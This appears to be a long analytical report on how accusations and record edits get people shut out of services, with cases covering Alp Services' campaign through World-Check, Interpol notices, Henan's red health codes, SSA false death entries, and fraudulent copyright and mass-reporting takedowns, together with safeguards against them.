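The officer is supposed to catch such an error by reading the sources behind the profile. Here the officer would have found a report in a respected newspaper, a Wikipedia entry and several articles apparently by different people. Some trading programs ignored the false AP tweet in 2013 because nothing else confirmed it, but Alp had supplied confirmation before it wrote to World-Check. The officer would have had to find out who wrote and paid for each article to discover that much of the evidence came from one office in Geneva.

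The customer is in a poor position to help, because banks seldom explain why they close an account. In many countries, banks are not allowed to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicion to the authorities. A customer who has never heard of World-Check also will not think to ask what information it holds.

### Why banks refuse together

World-Check's vendor tells subscribers that a listing does not imply guilt and that they should make their own inquiries. This is reasonable advice, but a bank usually has little to gain from following it. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from an oil trader and would have to spend $50,000 on investigators to clear the trader's name. If the trader turned out to be financing terrorism after all, the bank might pay a penalty of $1 billion. That is a plausible sum, since HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over weak controls on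 money laundering and breaches of sanctions. Let p be the chance that the trader is guilty despite a reassuring investigation. Over one year, keeping the customer pays only if

1,000,000 − 50,000 − p × 1,000,000,000 > 0,

which means that p must be below 0.00095, or roughly one in a thousand. Few investigators could promise that. The trader's own loss, which may be the whole company, does not enter the bank's calculation. Small customers do even worse. A charity that earns its bank $2,000 a year is not worth a $5,000 investigation, even if the bank faces no penalty at all.

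A customer wrongly refused by one bank can normally go to another, but this protects the customer only if the banks judge independently. If five banks investigate separately, each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest traders, and their errors are unrelated, all five will reject about one honest trader in 3.2 million (0.05⁵). If all five instead follow the same profile, and 5 per cent of honest traders' profiles are wrong, they will all reject one honest trader in 20. Sharing a source also makes an attacker's work easier, because a campaign has to mislead only one group of researchers instead of five compliance departments.

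Real banks fall between these extremes, since they have their own files and can disagree about the same profile. But VICE News' *Secret Blacklist Grows Even After Journalists Placed on ‘Terror’ List* reported that 49 of the 50 largest banks used World-Check, along with British police and intelligence services. Many institutions also consult other shared records, such as US death records. Banks also watch one another, so when one drops a customer, the others have another reason to worry about that customer.

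When World-Check removes a category from a customer's profile, the software stops raising the alert, but a bank does not have to reopen an account or renew a loan. The articles remain online, and the bank's file still records the earlier doubts. The calculation above also still applies, because correcting the profile does not reduce the chance of guilt to zero.

### What ruined the company, and why anyone wanted to

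It is harder to show that the listing in particular ruined Lord Energy. The Le Temps article might have frightened the banks by itself, and some of them may have been uneasy about the Nada name for years. Oil traders also fail for ordinary commercial reasons. Dawn's *UAE sued in $2.8bn US lawsuit over ‘dark PR’ disinformation op* (2024), an AFP report, describes Alp telling a representative of the UAE that it had bankrupted the company in less than two years. The boast shows that Alp wanted this result, but a contractor hoping for more work would have made it whatever the real cause was. The banks' internal records would be much better evidence, because they would show the date of each alert and what the compliance officers read before they decided. The campaign as a whole probably did serious harm, since events followed Alp's plan so closely, but how much of that harm came through World-Check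 is uncertain.

If the files are genuine, the evidence of intent is much stronger than in the case of the AP tweet. In June 2018 Brero wrote to his client, "The objective remains to paralyze the company." If the UAE did pay for this, a government used a private firm to turn a company's own banks against it, which is close to what Mazarr and colleagues at RAND feared. But they also expected attackers to want the public to distrust institutions, and there is no evidence in the record that Alp wanted this, since its plan relied on banks continuing to trust World-Check.

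The client's reason for choosing Lord Energy is in dispute. The files describe the targeting of the company as part of a campaign against Qatar and the Brotherhood. Nada's lawyers add a commercial motive, arguing that the UAE and its state oil company, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), saw Lord Energy as a growing rival. Both explanations could be true, but the second also helps the lawsuit, which relies partly on laws against false disparagement of a competitor.

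### The lawsuit and the criminal investigations

Nada sued in federal court in Washington on 24 January 2024. He asked for $2.77 billion, which Bloomberg describes as three times his actual losses together with lost profits and the defendants' own gains. The UAE and Alp did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

The defendants included Sylvain Besson, the journalist who wrote the Le Temps article. The court clerk entered a default against him, the usual step when a defendant fails to respond in time. In May 2024 his lawyer appeared and filed a motion to set the default aside, with the other side's consent, according to Law360's *Abu Dhabi National Oil Co*, a page of docket entries. Nada filed an amended complaint in August. The summary in OffshoreAlert's *Hazim Nada et al v. United Arab Emirates et al* (2024) still names the UAE, Alp, Brero and Besson. It no longer names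 ADNOC, the Emirati official Matar Humaid Al-Neyadi or the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, all of whom OffshoreAlert listed as defendants in January. US courts usually treat a sitting head of state as immune, which may explain the president's removal. The suit's later course is unclear, and its claims remain allegations.

French prosecutors opened an investigation after complaints from Mediapart, the anti-racism activist Rokhaya Diallo and others, but closed it in April 2024. The Brussels Times' *Investigation into Swiss agency accused of espionage closed* reports that police tried several times to reach Brero and his company but failed. Prosecutors also said they had sought more information from Mediapart without success. Mediapart's lawyer was astonished and said nobody had asked the site for documents or testimony. The prosecutors passed the matter to Switzerland.

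In December 2023, Swiss federal prosecutors combined several cases into one investigation of Brero and his associate Muriel Cavin. They suspect offences that include espionage and unlawful acts on behalf of a foreign state. The investigation's progress is unclear. Brero's lawyer did not immediately answer AFP's questions about the French decision. Both criminal investigations concern Alp's secret work for a foreign government. A conviction would not by itself prove that World-Check made a mistake or that a bank treated Nada unfairly.

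### Other errors in World-Check

World-Check profiles can be wrong even without a smear campaign. VICE News found that World-Check had kept the radio presenter Maajid Nawaz and the British-Palestinian journalist Azzam Tamimi in its terrorism category. Researchers had created the two profiles, each 20 pages long, more than 15 years earlier. World-Check deleted the profiles, and both men received payments.

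In 2017 Thomson Reuters apologised to Finsbury Park Mosque in London and paid it £10,000 in damages. Its World-Check database had listed the mosque under terrorism because of its history under the radical preacher Abu Hamza, although new trustees had taken it over in 2005. HSBC had closed the mosque's account in 2014, explaining only that the mosque fell outside its "risk appetite". The bank never confirmed that World-Check was the reason. The effect of a wrong profile is usually hard to establish, even when the vendor admits the error, because only the bank knows whether the profile led to its decision.

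Other disputes have reached the courts. OffshoreAlert records that a Mr Chodiev requested evidence to use in England against Refinitiv, which took over World-Check in 2018, over a profile he called damaging and poorly supported. It also records a complaint that the businessman Mehmet Faith Baltaci brought in December 2020 under data protection law. These filings give only the complainants' accounts, and they come from people who knew about their profiles and could afford lawyers, so they are weak evidence about other people with profiles.

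Outsiders rarely see the whole World-Check database, but in 2016 the security researcher Chris Vickery found a 2014 copy unprotected on the internet. It held about 2.2 million records. An error rate of 1 per cent would have meant 22,000 false or misleading profiles, but the real rate is unknown. The known errors are not a representative sample, because they came to light when the people concerned complained or journalists recognised their names. They do show that World-Check's researchers could leave a serious accusation in place for years on old or weak sources, a weakness that existed before Alp exploited it.

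### Alp's other targets

Lord Energy was one of many targets. Alp gave the UAE the names of more than 1,000 people and 400 organisations in 18 European countries, and described them as part of the Brotherhood's network. Some of the people had been convicted of terrorism, but according to the journalists who read the files, most of the alleged links to the Brotherhood were far-fetched, based on rumour or unfounded.

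Alp's campaign against Islamic Relief, a large Muslim aid charity, relied more on politicians and newspapers than on software. Middle East Eye's *UAE financed smear campaign against Islamic Relief charity, report says* states that the UAE put the charity on a list of 86 banned "terror" groups in 2014 and called it a branch of the Brotherhood, which the charity denies. Alp looked into the charity's trustees and passed material to The Times of London. In 2020 the newspaper reported antisemitic Facebook posts by one trustee, who resigned. The Bridge Initiative reports that the charity's German branch, which had been receiving millions of euros in funding, has received none since 2020, and attributes the loss to pressure Alp created.

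That may be partly true, but the posts were real, and a donor could reasonably object to them no matter who found them. Alp had promised its client damaging but truthful information. A safeguard that checks only whether each statement is accurate would miss a campaign in which a hidden sponsor pays people to search for the most damaging true information.

Kamel Jendoubi, a French-Tunisian human rights advocate, chaired a UN panel that reported in 2018 that the UAE might have committed war crimes in Yemen. Brero told the Emiratis that the first page of Google results about Jendoubi contained nothing critical, and offered to change this within six months for €150,000. Hostile articles followed, and Alp cited such material in Wikipedia entries in several languages. The French entry gained a controversies section in January 2019, most of which remained until spring 2021.

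On the English page, an anonymous editor removed similar claims, but the change was reversed as likely censorship. A smaller deletion with a fuller explanation succeeded in July 2022. Wikipedia's volunteers have good reason to suspect people who delete unflattering facts about themselves, and they can mistake a victim correcting a smear for one of those people.

### Interpol notices

A government can also spread an accusation through Interpol, which police forces in 196 countries use to exchange information. At a member's request, Interpol issues a red notice, which asks police worldwide to find a person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. It is not an international arrest warrant, and each country decides how to respond. Interpol does not judge whether the person is guilty.

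A government that wants to pursue a critic abroad can therefore charge the critic with fraud, obtain a warrant from its own courts and request a notice. Computers at foreign borders will then flag the critic's passport. Screening databases also collect published notices, so a bank may receive an alert about the same person. This is more effective than Alp's method in one respect, because the entry is accurate. The person is wanted in that country, and a compliance officer who checks the entry will find an official source.

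Interpol has stronger safeguards than a commercial database. Its constitution forbids any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. A task force reviews red notices before publication, and an independent commission hears complaints and can have an entry deleted. Interpol also has a policy against issuing notices for refugees at the request of the country they fled. But reviewers can recognise an openly political charge more easily than a false accusation of fraud, and they depend largely on what the requesting country tells them. Members can also send each other similar requests, called diffusions, which may reach foreign police before Interpol has examined them. Deleting a notice does not automatically remove copies that national police forces have made.

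Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, had refugee status in Australia when Thai police detained him in Bangkok in November 2018 on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. The notice broke Interpol's policy on refugees, and Interpol withdrew it within days. Bahrain kept seeking his extradition, and Thailand held him until February 2019.

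## Officials who changed records so that people were refused

Alp Services had to persuade World-Check's researchers to accept an accusation, and Bahrain had to get its notice past Interpol, but officials who run a database can make the entry themselves without breaking in. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of China's Henan province, changed the records of people trying to recover money from failing banks. In April 2025, officials at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) did the same with the records of immigrants the government wanted to leave the country.

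### Red codes for bank depositors

In mid-April 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan found they could not withdraw their savings online. Nobody knew exactly how much was stuck, but Central Banking's *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan* gives a common press estimate of about 40 billion yuan, or roughly $6 billion. Many customers lived outside the province, and some set off for Zhengzhou to protest or demand their money.

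Since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese local governments had used phone apps that gave each person a coloured health code based on location tracking and other data about exposure to the virus, Asia Financial explains. People scanned a printed code at the entrance to a station, hotel or shop, and needed a green health code to go in. According to Sixth Tone, only infected people and their close contacts were supposed to get a red code.

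The depositors' health codes turned red even though they did not meet the criteria. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names the people an official investigation held responsible. Feng Xianbin, who headed a department of the city's epidemic control centre, made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. They had two officials and a manager at a city data company carry it out. According to the findings, the officials overrode the result rather than falsifying test data. The codes turned red when depositors scanned a venue code in Henan, so the officials must have had a list of the banks' customers, which is irrelevant to infection risk.

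The investigation counted 1,317 people. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* reports that 446 of them had scanned a venue code in Zhengzhou, while the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a copy sent to them. Central Banking, citing CNN, reports that some depositors who reached the city went straight to a quarantine hotel and were then put on trains home.

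After depositors complained publicly, the city's discipline authorities announced an investigation on 17 June (Cao, 2022, *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*). Five days later they announced that they had punished all five officials involved (The Star, 2022, *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors*). The penalties were disciplinary, not criminal. The case drew attention across China and abroad, and state media joined the criticism. Global Times wrote that the arbitrary red codes had "severely damaged the seriousness of the regulations" on health codes. Such criticism blamed a few local officials and defended the code itself. Because the city's own discipline commission investigated the city officials, its findings are also weak evidence about whether anyone more senior knew.

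About three weeks later, more depositors found that their codes had turned red. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that many said their codes went green as soon as they called the city hotline. This could have been a software fault that staff quickly fixed, or a second attempt to keep people away. The depositors could not tell which, but after June they had good reason to suspect a second attempt. Mazarr and colleagues at RAND expected that a proven manipulation would make people suspicious of later errors too, although the evidence here comes only from people who complained.

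### Living people in the file of the dead

The SSA pays pensions and disability benefits and issues the Social Security numbers that people in the United States give to employers, banks and tax offices. Its master database, the Numident, has a record for each number, with a field for the date of death. When somebody fills in that field, SSA software copies the entry overnight into the Death Master File, which held more than 142 million records in 2025, according to KSL NewsRadio's *What we know about the Social Security Administration listing thousands*.

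Other institutions receive the data in two versions. The Social Security Administration's *Requesting SSA's Death Information* explains that certain federal and state agencies get the full file. The Commerce Department sells banks and credit companies a public version that omits the deaths states report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Death Data*, the full file also feeds Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that agencies use to check payments. American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* reports that about 230 companies and agencies, including all three national credit bureaus, could use the public version in April 2025 and received weekly and monthly updates. A lender that never buys the file can therefore learn of a "death" from a credit report. Employers may learn of it when they check a new worker's number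 against SSA records.

When the Social Security Administration (SSA) lists someone as dead, their benefits stop, and banks use the entry to close accounts and recover debts from the estate. Joyce Evans, a Baltimore woman the SSA had wrongly listed as dead, lost her bank accounts and Medicare coverage, and her house was foreclosed on, according to her lawyer. The Social Security Advisory Board (2019) had already warned that such errors severely disrupt people's finances.

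On 7 April 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, sent the SSA two memos asking it to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. Emails that the Social Security Administration (2025) released under the Freedom of Information Act show that Leland Dudek, its acting commissioner, received the request at 6:52 that evening and accepted it at 7:28. Dudek wrote that the agency had no proper way to cancel a person's number. He therefore ordered staff to rename the Death Master File the "Ineligible Master File" and add the people Homeland Security named, whose "financial lives" would be "terminated". He later told The Washington Post that he had chosen the new name because of legal concerns, saying "Death is a state of ineligibility" (republished in the Daily Herald as *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7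 million living people as dead*). Banks' computers still received a date of death for people added to the renamed file.

Jeremiah Schofield, a senior SSA executive who retired in October 2025, gave the fullest account of what happened next. Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) published his sworn declaration and a longer disclosure, which also draws on anonymous colleagues. Schofield's office refused to make the entries because SSA rules require evidence of death, such as a death certificate or a funeral director's statement. Agency lawyers agreed with him. Scott Coulter, the chief information officer, then had his own staff make the entries. Coulter had come to the SSA with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, and told staff that the White House was calling him about the list. His staff checked overnight that the names matched the numbers and flagged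 about 40 that did not. Every entry had the same date of death, 8 March 2025, a month before Noem's request.

The agency later gave its inspector general a count of 6,231 people (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The White House said, without offering evidence, that they were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, and that on 8 April the government had ended their temporary permission to stay. The Washington Post found that the list included a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old, and SSA staff who checked some of the youngest people found no sign of crimes. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, gave a different reason to American Banker, saying that removing the "monetary incentive" to stay would encourage people to "self-deport". *Social Security is classifying more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead* (Weissert and Hussein, 2025) also reported that the aim was to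 make them leave. That aim explains the presence of children on the list better than the claim about terrorism and crime does.

Living people are also recorded as dead by mistake. In March 2025, the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) put the error rate at less than one-third of 1 per cent of more than three million death reports a year. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) reports that the agency found 12,504 wrong entries among 5.6 million for 2025, or 0.22 per cent. The audit does not specify whether that total includes the immigrants. Either way, the SSA deliberately made about as many false entries in April as it makes by accident in six months.

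Subscribers to the public file would have struggled to notice the 6,231 extra entries, because that spring the SSA was also adding death dates for millions of people who would have been older than 115. American Banker found roughly 3 million deaths in recent weekly updates, and 6,231 is 0.2 per cent of that. A weekly update normally held about 11,000 deaths, so the same number of extra entries would have raised a normal week's total by more than half.

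### Reversal and the second list

Within two weeks, nearly three dozen people had gone to SSA offices, proved they were alive and had their records restored, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. In a 30 April letter to Dudek, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), senators called the entries illegal and unconstitutional. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* argued that the entries threatened the system's integrity and its solvency, since immigrants who cannot work legally stop paying into it.

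In early June 2025 the SSA removed the death entries for the whole group. From 23 June it marked their records with a "special indicator" instead, which means the person may have received the Social Security number properly but has no current immigration status. The indicator is more accurate than a date of death, but it may still have a powerful effect. Korea Daily's *Trump Used Social Security Data to Build Immigration Tracking System* quotes Dudek on a later government notice about such codes: "You can literally cut off anyone's financial life you want."

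The main lawsuit from this period, brought by the public employees' union AFSCME, concerned DOGE's access to SSA data, not the death entries. A federal judge restricted that access in March 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June. Schofield's lawyers argue that the April entries violated the judge's order and that the people listed could sue under the Privacy Act, which requires agencies to keep accurate records.

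Schofield also says that in late April 2025 Homeland Security sent a second, much larger list of 2.7 million people to be marked as dead. A colleague checked a random sample of 25 and found that none was dead. Only two needed further investigation of their immigration status, and most of the rest were citizens or permanent residents. Schofield gave these figures from memory because he had destroyed his documents when he left, as the law required. Even with so small a sample, if 23 of the 25 were in the country lawfully, the share on the full list would very probably be between 74 and 99 per cent, or at least 2 million people.

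According to Schofield, Jon Koval, a DOGE official then working with Homeland Security, explained the purpose on a speakerphone call without knowing that Schofield was listening: people would either find life so hard that they left, or go to an SSA office for help and end up in detention. Koval did not respond to The Washington Post's request for comment. The SSA says it never added the 2.7 million names. FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports that SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano told Congress in June 2026 that the agency had not added living people to the file "from the day I've been here". Bisignano took over after Dudek, so his answer does not cover April 2025.

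### Safeguards against insiders

Passwords and permissions did not prevent the changes in Zhengzhou or at the SSA, because the staff involved had permission to make them, although the reasons for the changes were false. Venues, banks and agencies all relied on a single field, much as Lord Energy's banks relied on World-Check, so one edit was enough to make many separate systems refuse the same person. Both cases were integrity attacks, but neither group of officials seems to have wanted the public to distrust the system, because they needed everyone else to keep obeying it.

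A log records who made a change, when, and on what evidence. Zhengzhou's investigators named five people within days, whereas Schofield, in a disclosure made more than a year after the event, still could not name the person who entered the 6,231 death dates. The SSA's ordinary records are also incomplete. In a sample of 175 beneficiaries wrongly listed as dead, its inspector general found that staff had not properly documented 78 of the corrections, and 61 of those had no entry on the required screen. Even a perfect log helps only after the harm is done, and only if someone independent acts on it. The inspector general learned in 2025 that Dudek had ordered the April entries, and then decided not to examine them further.

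Requiring a second person to approve each change would catch a lone clerk with a grudge, but it would probably have failed in these cases, because five people cooperated in Zhengzhou and the order at the SSA came from the agency's leadership. Separating duties did not help much either. According to Global Times, the provincial bureau that processed Henan's health-code data told reporters it had no right to decide who got which colour, but the city officials who made that decision found people who could implement it. At the SSA, one office refused the order and another carried it out.

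To stop this, the software would have to reject the change until someone outside the chain of command confirmed the facts. That could have been a public health doctor with a record of the infection or contact in Henan, or the state office or funeral home that reported the death at the SSA. The approver also needs to be able to refuse safely. Schofield admits that he did not block invented death dates for people who would have been over 120, partly because he feared for his job. His supervisor, who agreed that the 6,231 entries were illegal, left the agency within two weeks, and he believes she was forced out.

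Giving notice before a death entry takes effect is a simple way to check it, because a living person can reply. SSA staff had planned a similar check for the records of people over 115. After a trial batch, they would wait two to four weeks to see whether anyone came in to report that their benefits had stopped. Dudek told them to go ahead without waiting. During a delay the agency might keep paying people who have died, but the delay could apply only to entries that lack a death certificate or similar proof. Health officials cannot wait weeks when an infection is spreading. They could, however, show the person the date and place of the supposed contact, and these details would have been hard to invent for 871 people who were not in the city.

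Appeals come last, and they work only if people feel safe enough to use them. Someone the SSA has listed as dead must go to an office in person with documents, and may wait weeks for an appointment. If Koval's plan was as Schofield describes it, the appeal was also a way to find people to deport. The small number who came forward in April is therefore weak evidence of how many were harmed. After a successful appeal, the SSA removes the false death date from its own files, but the person still has to show a letter from the SSA to banks, landlords and anyone else who acted on it.

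In October 2026 the SSA announced that it had added 17 million missing dates of death and strengthened its controls against manual data entry errors, according to *Social Security Administration Corrects Nearly 15% of Active Social Security Numbers* (2026). These controls should catch a clerk who types the wrong number, but it is much less clear that they would stop a commissioner who deliberately orders a false entry.

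## False complaints that make platforms remove accounts and pages

The officials in Zhengzhou and at the SSA could shut people out because they controlled an official database. Anyone can attempt something similar online by submitting a false complaint through a web form, which is an integrity attack on the platform if it succeeds. Platforms ask the public to report threats, fraud and stolen work, and they often remove a post, an account or a search result before anyone has confirmed that the complaint is true.

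### From complaint to appeal

Rosa, an invented designer, sells T-shirts through her own website, and a rival wants her site removed from Google's search results. He starts with Google's copyright form, which Google (2023) described in a lawsuit against people who had abused it. He enters a name, an email address, the design that Rosa supposedly copied and the address of her page. He then ticks a box to swear, under penalty of perjury, that he owns the copyright or represents the owner, though nothing on the form proves it.

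Google then sorts the notice, using software for some checks, such as whether the page is in its index, and people for others. If the notice contains everything the law requires, Google will usually delist the page, so it stays online but no longer appears in search results. The removal is provisional, and Rosa can send a counter-notice explaining why she has the right to sell the design, but she has to find out about the removal first.

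YouTube's staff may refuse a suspicious request or ask for more information before removing a video, according to its copyright transparency report. Once YouTube accepts a counter-notice, it restores the video unless the complainant shows within 10 business days that they have gone to court. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated much of its process. It does not check a complainant's identity before acting, and repeated complaints can get a whole account suspended, according to Malwarebytes' *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026), which summarises a BBC investigation.

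Users can report threats, nudity or impersonation without swearing an oath. They typically pick a reason from a menu, and software, a moderator or both check the account against the platform's rules. Mass reporting is the coordinated filing of such complaints to get an account wrongly removed. Outsiders do not know how much weight platforms give to the number of complaints, but attackers evidently think that filing more of them helps.

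### Why platforms lean towards removal

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, protects a platform from copyright claims over its users' material if it removes that material promptly after a valid notice. The platform does not have to investigate who owns the work, and the law also protects it if it removes legitimate material in good faith. US law protects platforms from most other claims over what their users post, so a false copyright notice is more effective than a libel complaint.

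Suppose Rosa's page earns Google $20 a year in advertising, and losing a copyright case over it would cost Google $50,000. Keeping the page for a year is profitable on average only if the chance of losing such a case is below 20 ÷ 50,000, or one in 2,500. Finding out who drew the design would probably cost more than $20. The banks that dropped Lord Energy faced much the same calculation, and in both cases it leaves out the customer's loss.

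The volume of complaints adds to the pressure. In 2023, Google received complaints about more than 600 million web addresses. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reported that the total for 2025 exceeded five billion, or about 14 million a day. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, cites an estimate that 100 Google reviewers deal with more than a million requests a day. If they read every request, each reviewer would have less than three seconds per request in an eight-hour day, so software must settle most of them.

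### Mass reports against Vietnamese activists

In December 2021 Meta removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that had filed false reports against activists and other public critics of the Vietnamese government. According to *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), the operators mainly used authentic and duplicate accounts and submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets. Many also ran fake accounts that posed as an activist and then reported the real activist as the fake, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

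Nguyen Van Dai, who founded the activist group Brotherhood of Democracy, told Radio Free Asia that such complaints had got his account suspended five times that year, for about a month each time. This is a single case, and Meta did not say in its announcement how many of the network's complaints had succeeded.

Meta did not publicly name a sponsor either. Viet Tan's *Harmful network targets Vietnamese civil society* cites internal Facebook documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In them, the company had medium to high confidence that Vietnamese government and military bodies commissioned and directed activity of this kind. Viet Tan is an opposition group and a target of the reports, so it is not neutral, but the documents come from the company with the most information about the accounts. After the removal, the state-run People's Army newspaper misquoted a Meta official to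 suggest that Meta had deleted accounts that opposed the government.

A year earlier, Facebook's *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam* (2020) had described the same tactic in Bangladesh, where a group broke into some accounts and coordinated reports to get others removed. It is hard to tell whether mass reporting has since declined. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has no section on it, although the company still lists mass-reporting networks among the threats it removes. The report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which Meta thinks somebody was storing for later use. Somebody could use such accounts to file complaints as easily as to promote a scam, but Meta gave no evidence that anyone had used them for complaints.

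### Copyright notices against rival shops

In November 2023, Google sued Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, two men it believed to be living in Vietnam, accusing them of filing thousands of fraudulent copyright notices over several years. Google linked them to at least 65 accounts and to notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, and suspected that their notices against another half a million were also false. Many of the targeted pages belonged to online T-shirt shops, and the men seemed to be connected with competing shops.

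The notices were often crude. Some claimed to come from Amazon, Taylor Swift or a basketball team. One asserted Elon Musk's rights over a shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician", and others listed the complainant's company as "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". If Google acted on these notices, it probably did so without anyone reading them.

Between August and December 2022, the men targeted more than 35,000 web addresses belonging to one of Google's large advertisers. Google put that customer's lost revenue at over $5 million and its own loss at $2 million to $3 million, but did not explain how it had calculated either figure. It also gave two accounts of how many pages it had removed, saying "a significant number" of those targeted in one passage and more than 117,000 in another.

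Nobody tested these claims in court because the defendants never appeared. In September 2024 a judge gave Google a default judgment and an injunction that forbids the two men from sending false notices or opening new Google accounts, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. Google had sought damages in its complaint but asked for no money when it applied for the default judgment.

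### Removal for hire

Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation management company, charged clients to remove unwelcome material about them. Forbidden Stories, a group of journalists who continue the work of threatened reporters, obtained nearly 50,000 of the company's internal documents. Rueckert (2023) reports in *The Gravediggers* that the documents listed about 1,500 current and former clients. Some had been convicted of serious crimes. Others had a better case for wanting old stories removed. One was a pilot who had been accused of working with drug cartels, but the authorities later dropped all charges.

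The files show how a client paid to get one article removed. In January 2018 Daniel Sánchez of Página 66, a small Mexican news site, reported on the troubled record of a surveillance company that his state's governor had hired. In April 2019 the founder of the surveillance company's parent company hired Eliminalia, paying more than €12,000 to have 13 articles removed and three search results cleaned up. Sánchez then received an email, supposedly from the European Union, that accused him of breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but he kept the article online.

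In January 2020 a copyright complaint reached Digital Ocean, the American company that hosted the site. As evidence, it linked to a copy of the article on another website, with a false author and an earlier date. Digital Ocean told Sánchez to remove the article or lose the whole site. He appealed without success and took the article down. The man named as the complainant later said that somebody had used his name without his consent. Eliminalia declined to comment, and its lawyers objected to Forbidden Stories' questions.

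The article stayed the same, but the complainant had manipulated the dates on two web pages, the only evidence that Digital Ocean was likely to compare. Alp Services did something similar when it supplied articles for World-Check's researchers to find.

Other sellers are still in this business. In late July 2026 YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, an investigative outlet in Georgia, after copyright complaints about three videos, one of which showed a politician's wife's collection of luxury handbags. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) describes how a reporter posed as a customer and emailed one of the complainants. A man in India replied that he had closed the channel and that his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 a video. He said the order had come through another vendor and that he did not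 know the client, who may or may not have been one of the politicians in the videos. YouTube later restored the channel.

Some complainants have no client and want a ransom. The owner of an Instagram account about history told the BBC that he had paid $50 in cryptocurrency to end a series of false claims, but the scammers immediately targeted him again. SFLC.in's *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) reports that several Indian creators approached the group with similar stories. In an Indian court case, Meta acknowledged that 13 copyright notices against one user were fraudulent.

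A Florida lawsuit alleges that a seller of $120 books of dog photographs hired a contractor to close a rival's pages with copyright notices. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* reports that the contractor later offered to withdraw the notices and identify his client if the rival deactivated its pages for 30 hours, which would have let him collect his fee.

### How common false complaints are

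YouTube publishes some of the most useful figures. For the second half of 2023, it reported what happened to the videos people asked it to remove, broken down by tool.

| YouTube copyright tool | Judged abusive | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Public web form, open to anyone | 6.17% | 86.30% |
| Copyright Match Tool, limited access | 0.96% | 94.93% |
| Enterprise Webform, limited access | 0.00% | 98.60% |

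The rate of abusive requests detected on the public form was again above 6 per cent in 2025. This rate excludes false claims that deceived YouTube's reviewers, which are among the removals. The share of abuse that reviewers catch is unknown. Suppose people request the removal of 1,000 videos and reviewers reject 62 requests as abusive. The reviewers have wrongly removed about three videos if they catch 95 per cent of abuse, and 31 if they catch two-thirds.

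Abuse probably accounts for a tiny share of the addresses reported to Google Search. In 2025, Link-Busters, a company working for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of the five billion addresses. Nearly all of these were on pirate libraries, and TorrentFreak considers the company's record good. Google removed about 54 per cent of the addresses and rejected about 3 per cent because it saw a problem. Most of the rest were not in its index or had already been reported. The 117,000 addresses in Google's lawsuit would be 0.002 per cent of that year's total. But because pirate libraries dominate these figures, they give little idea of the risk to a small newspaper with a powerful enemy.

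A high acceptance rate does not prove that complaints are honest either. In the first half of 2026, copyright complainants asked Microsoft to remove 254.7 million web addresses from its Bing search engine, and it accepted 99.71 per cent of them. That figure excludes requests Microsoft had already rejected as incomplete, and it does not measure how many of the accepted claims were true.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed about 50 million, or 30 per cent, of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed to them. The total cannot be used to estimate how often malicious complaints succeed, because many of the reversals must have corrected mistakes by software or moderators with no false complaint involved, and people who appeal are more likely than others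 to have a good case.

Researchers can also search Lumen, a public archive of removal requests based at Harvard, but Search Engine Journal points out that a notice in the archive does not show whether the claim was valid or whether the platform acted on it. *Who Watches the Watchmen*, a 2019 study of online complaints, cites earlier research on 320 notices, which found that 20 per cent of senders made weak copyright claims. A weak claim may be an honest mistake, and the share of all complaints that are deliberately false is still unknown.

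### Whom the targets blame

If victims cannot see who complained, they may conclude that the platform or a government has censored them. A hidden attacker could thus turn them against an institution that was also deceived. Victims receive varying amounts of information. YouTube gave Monitori the complainants' names and a working email address. When a false notice removed a Press Gazette article from Google search in June 2026, Google told the British trade publication, which Waugh writes for, nothing. Its staff learned of the removal from search specialists who were following the story.

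Even victims who know about the false complaints tend to blame the platform too. Michel Tran Duc of Viet Tan told Global Voices about thousands of paid trolls (*How Vietnam's state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy*, 2023), but also complained of decisions by "Meta's bot". Waugh's article accuses Google of allowing the abuse to happen. Sánchez called his experience "subtle censorship". They understood the cause, but objected that the platform had accepted an accusation it could have checked.

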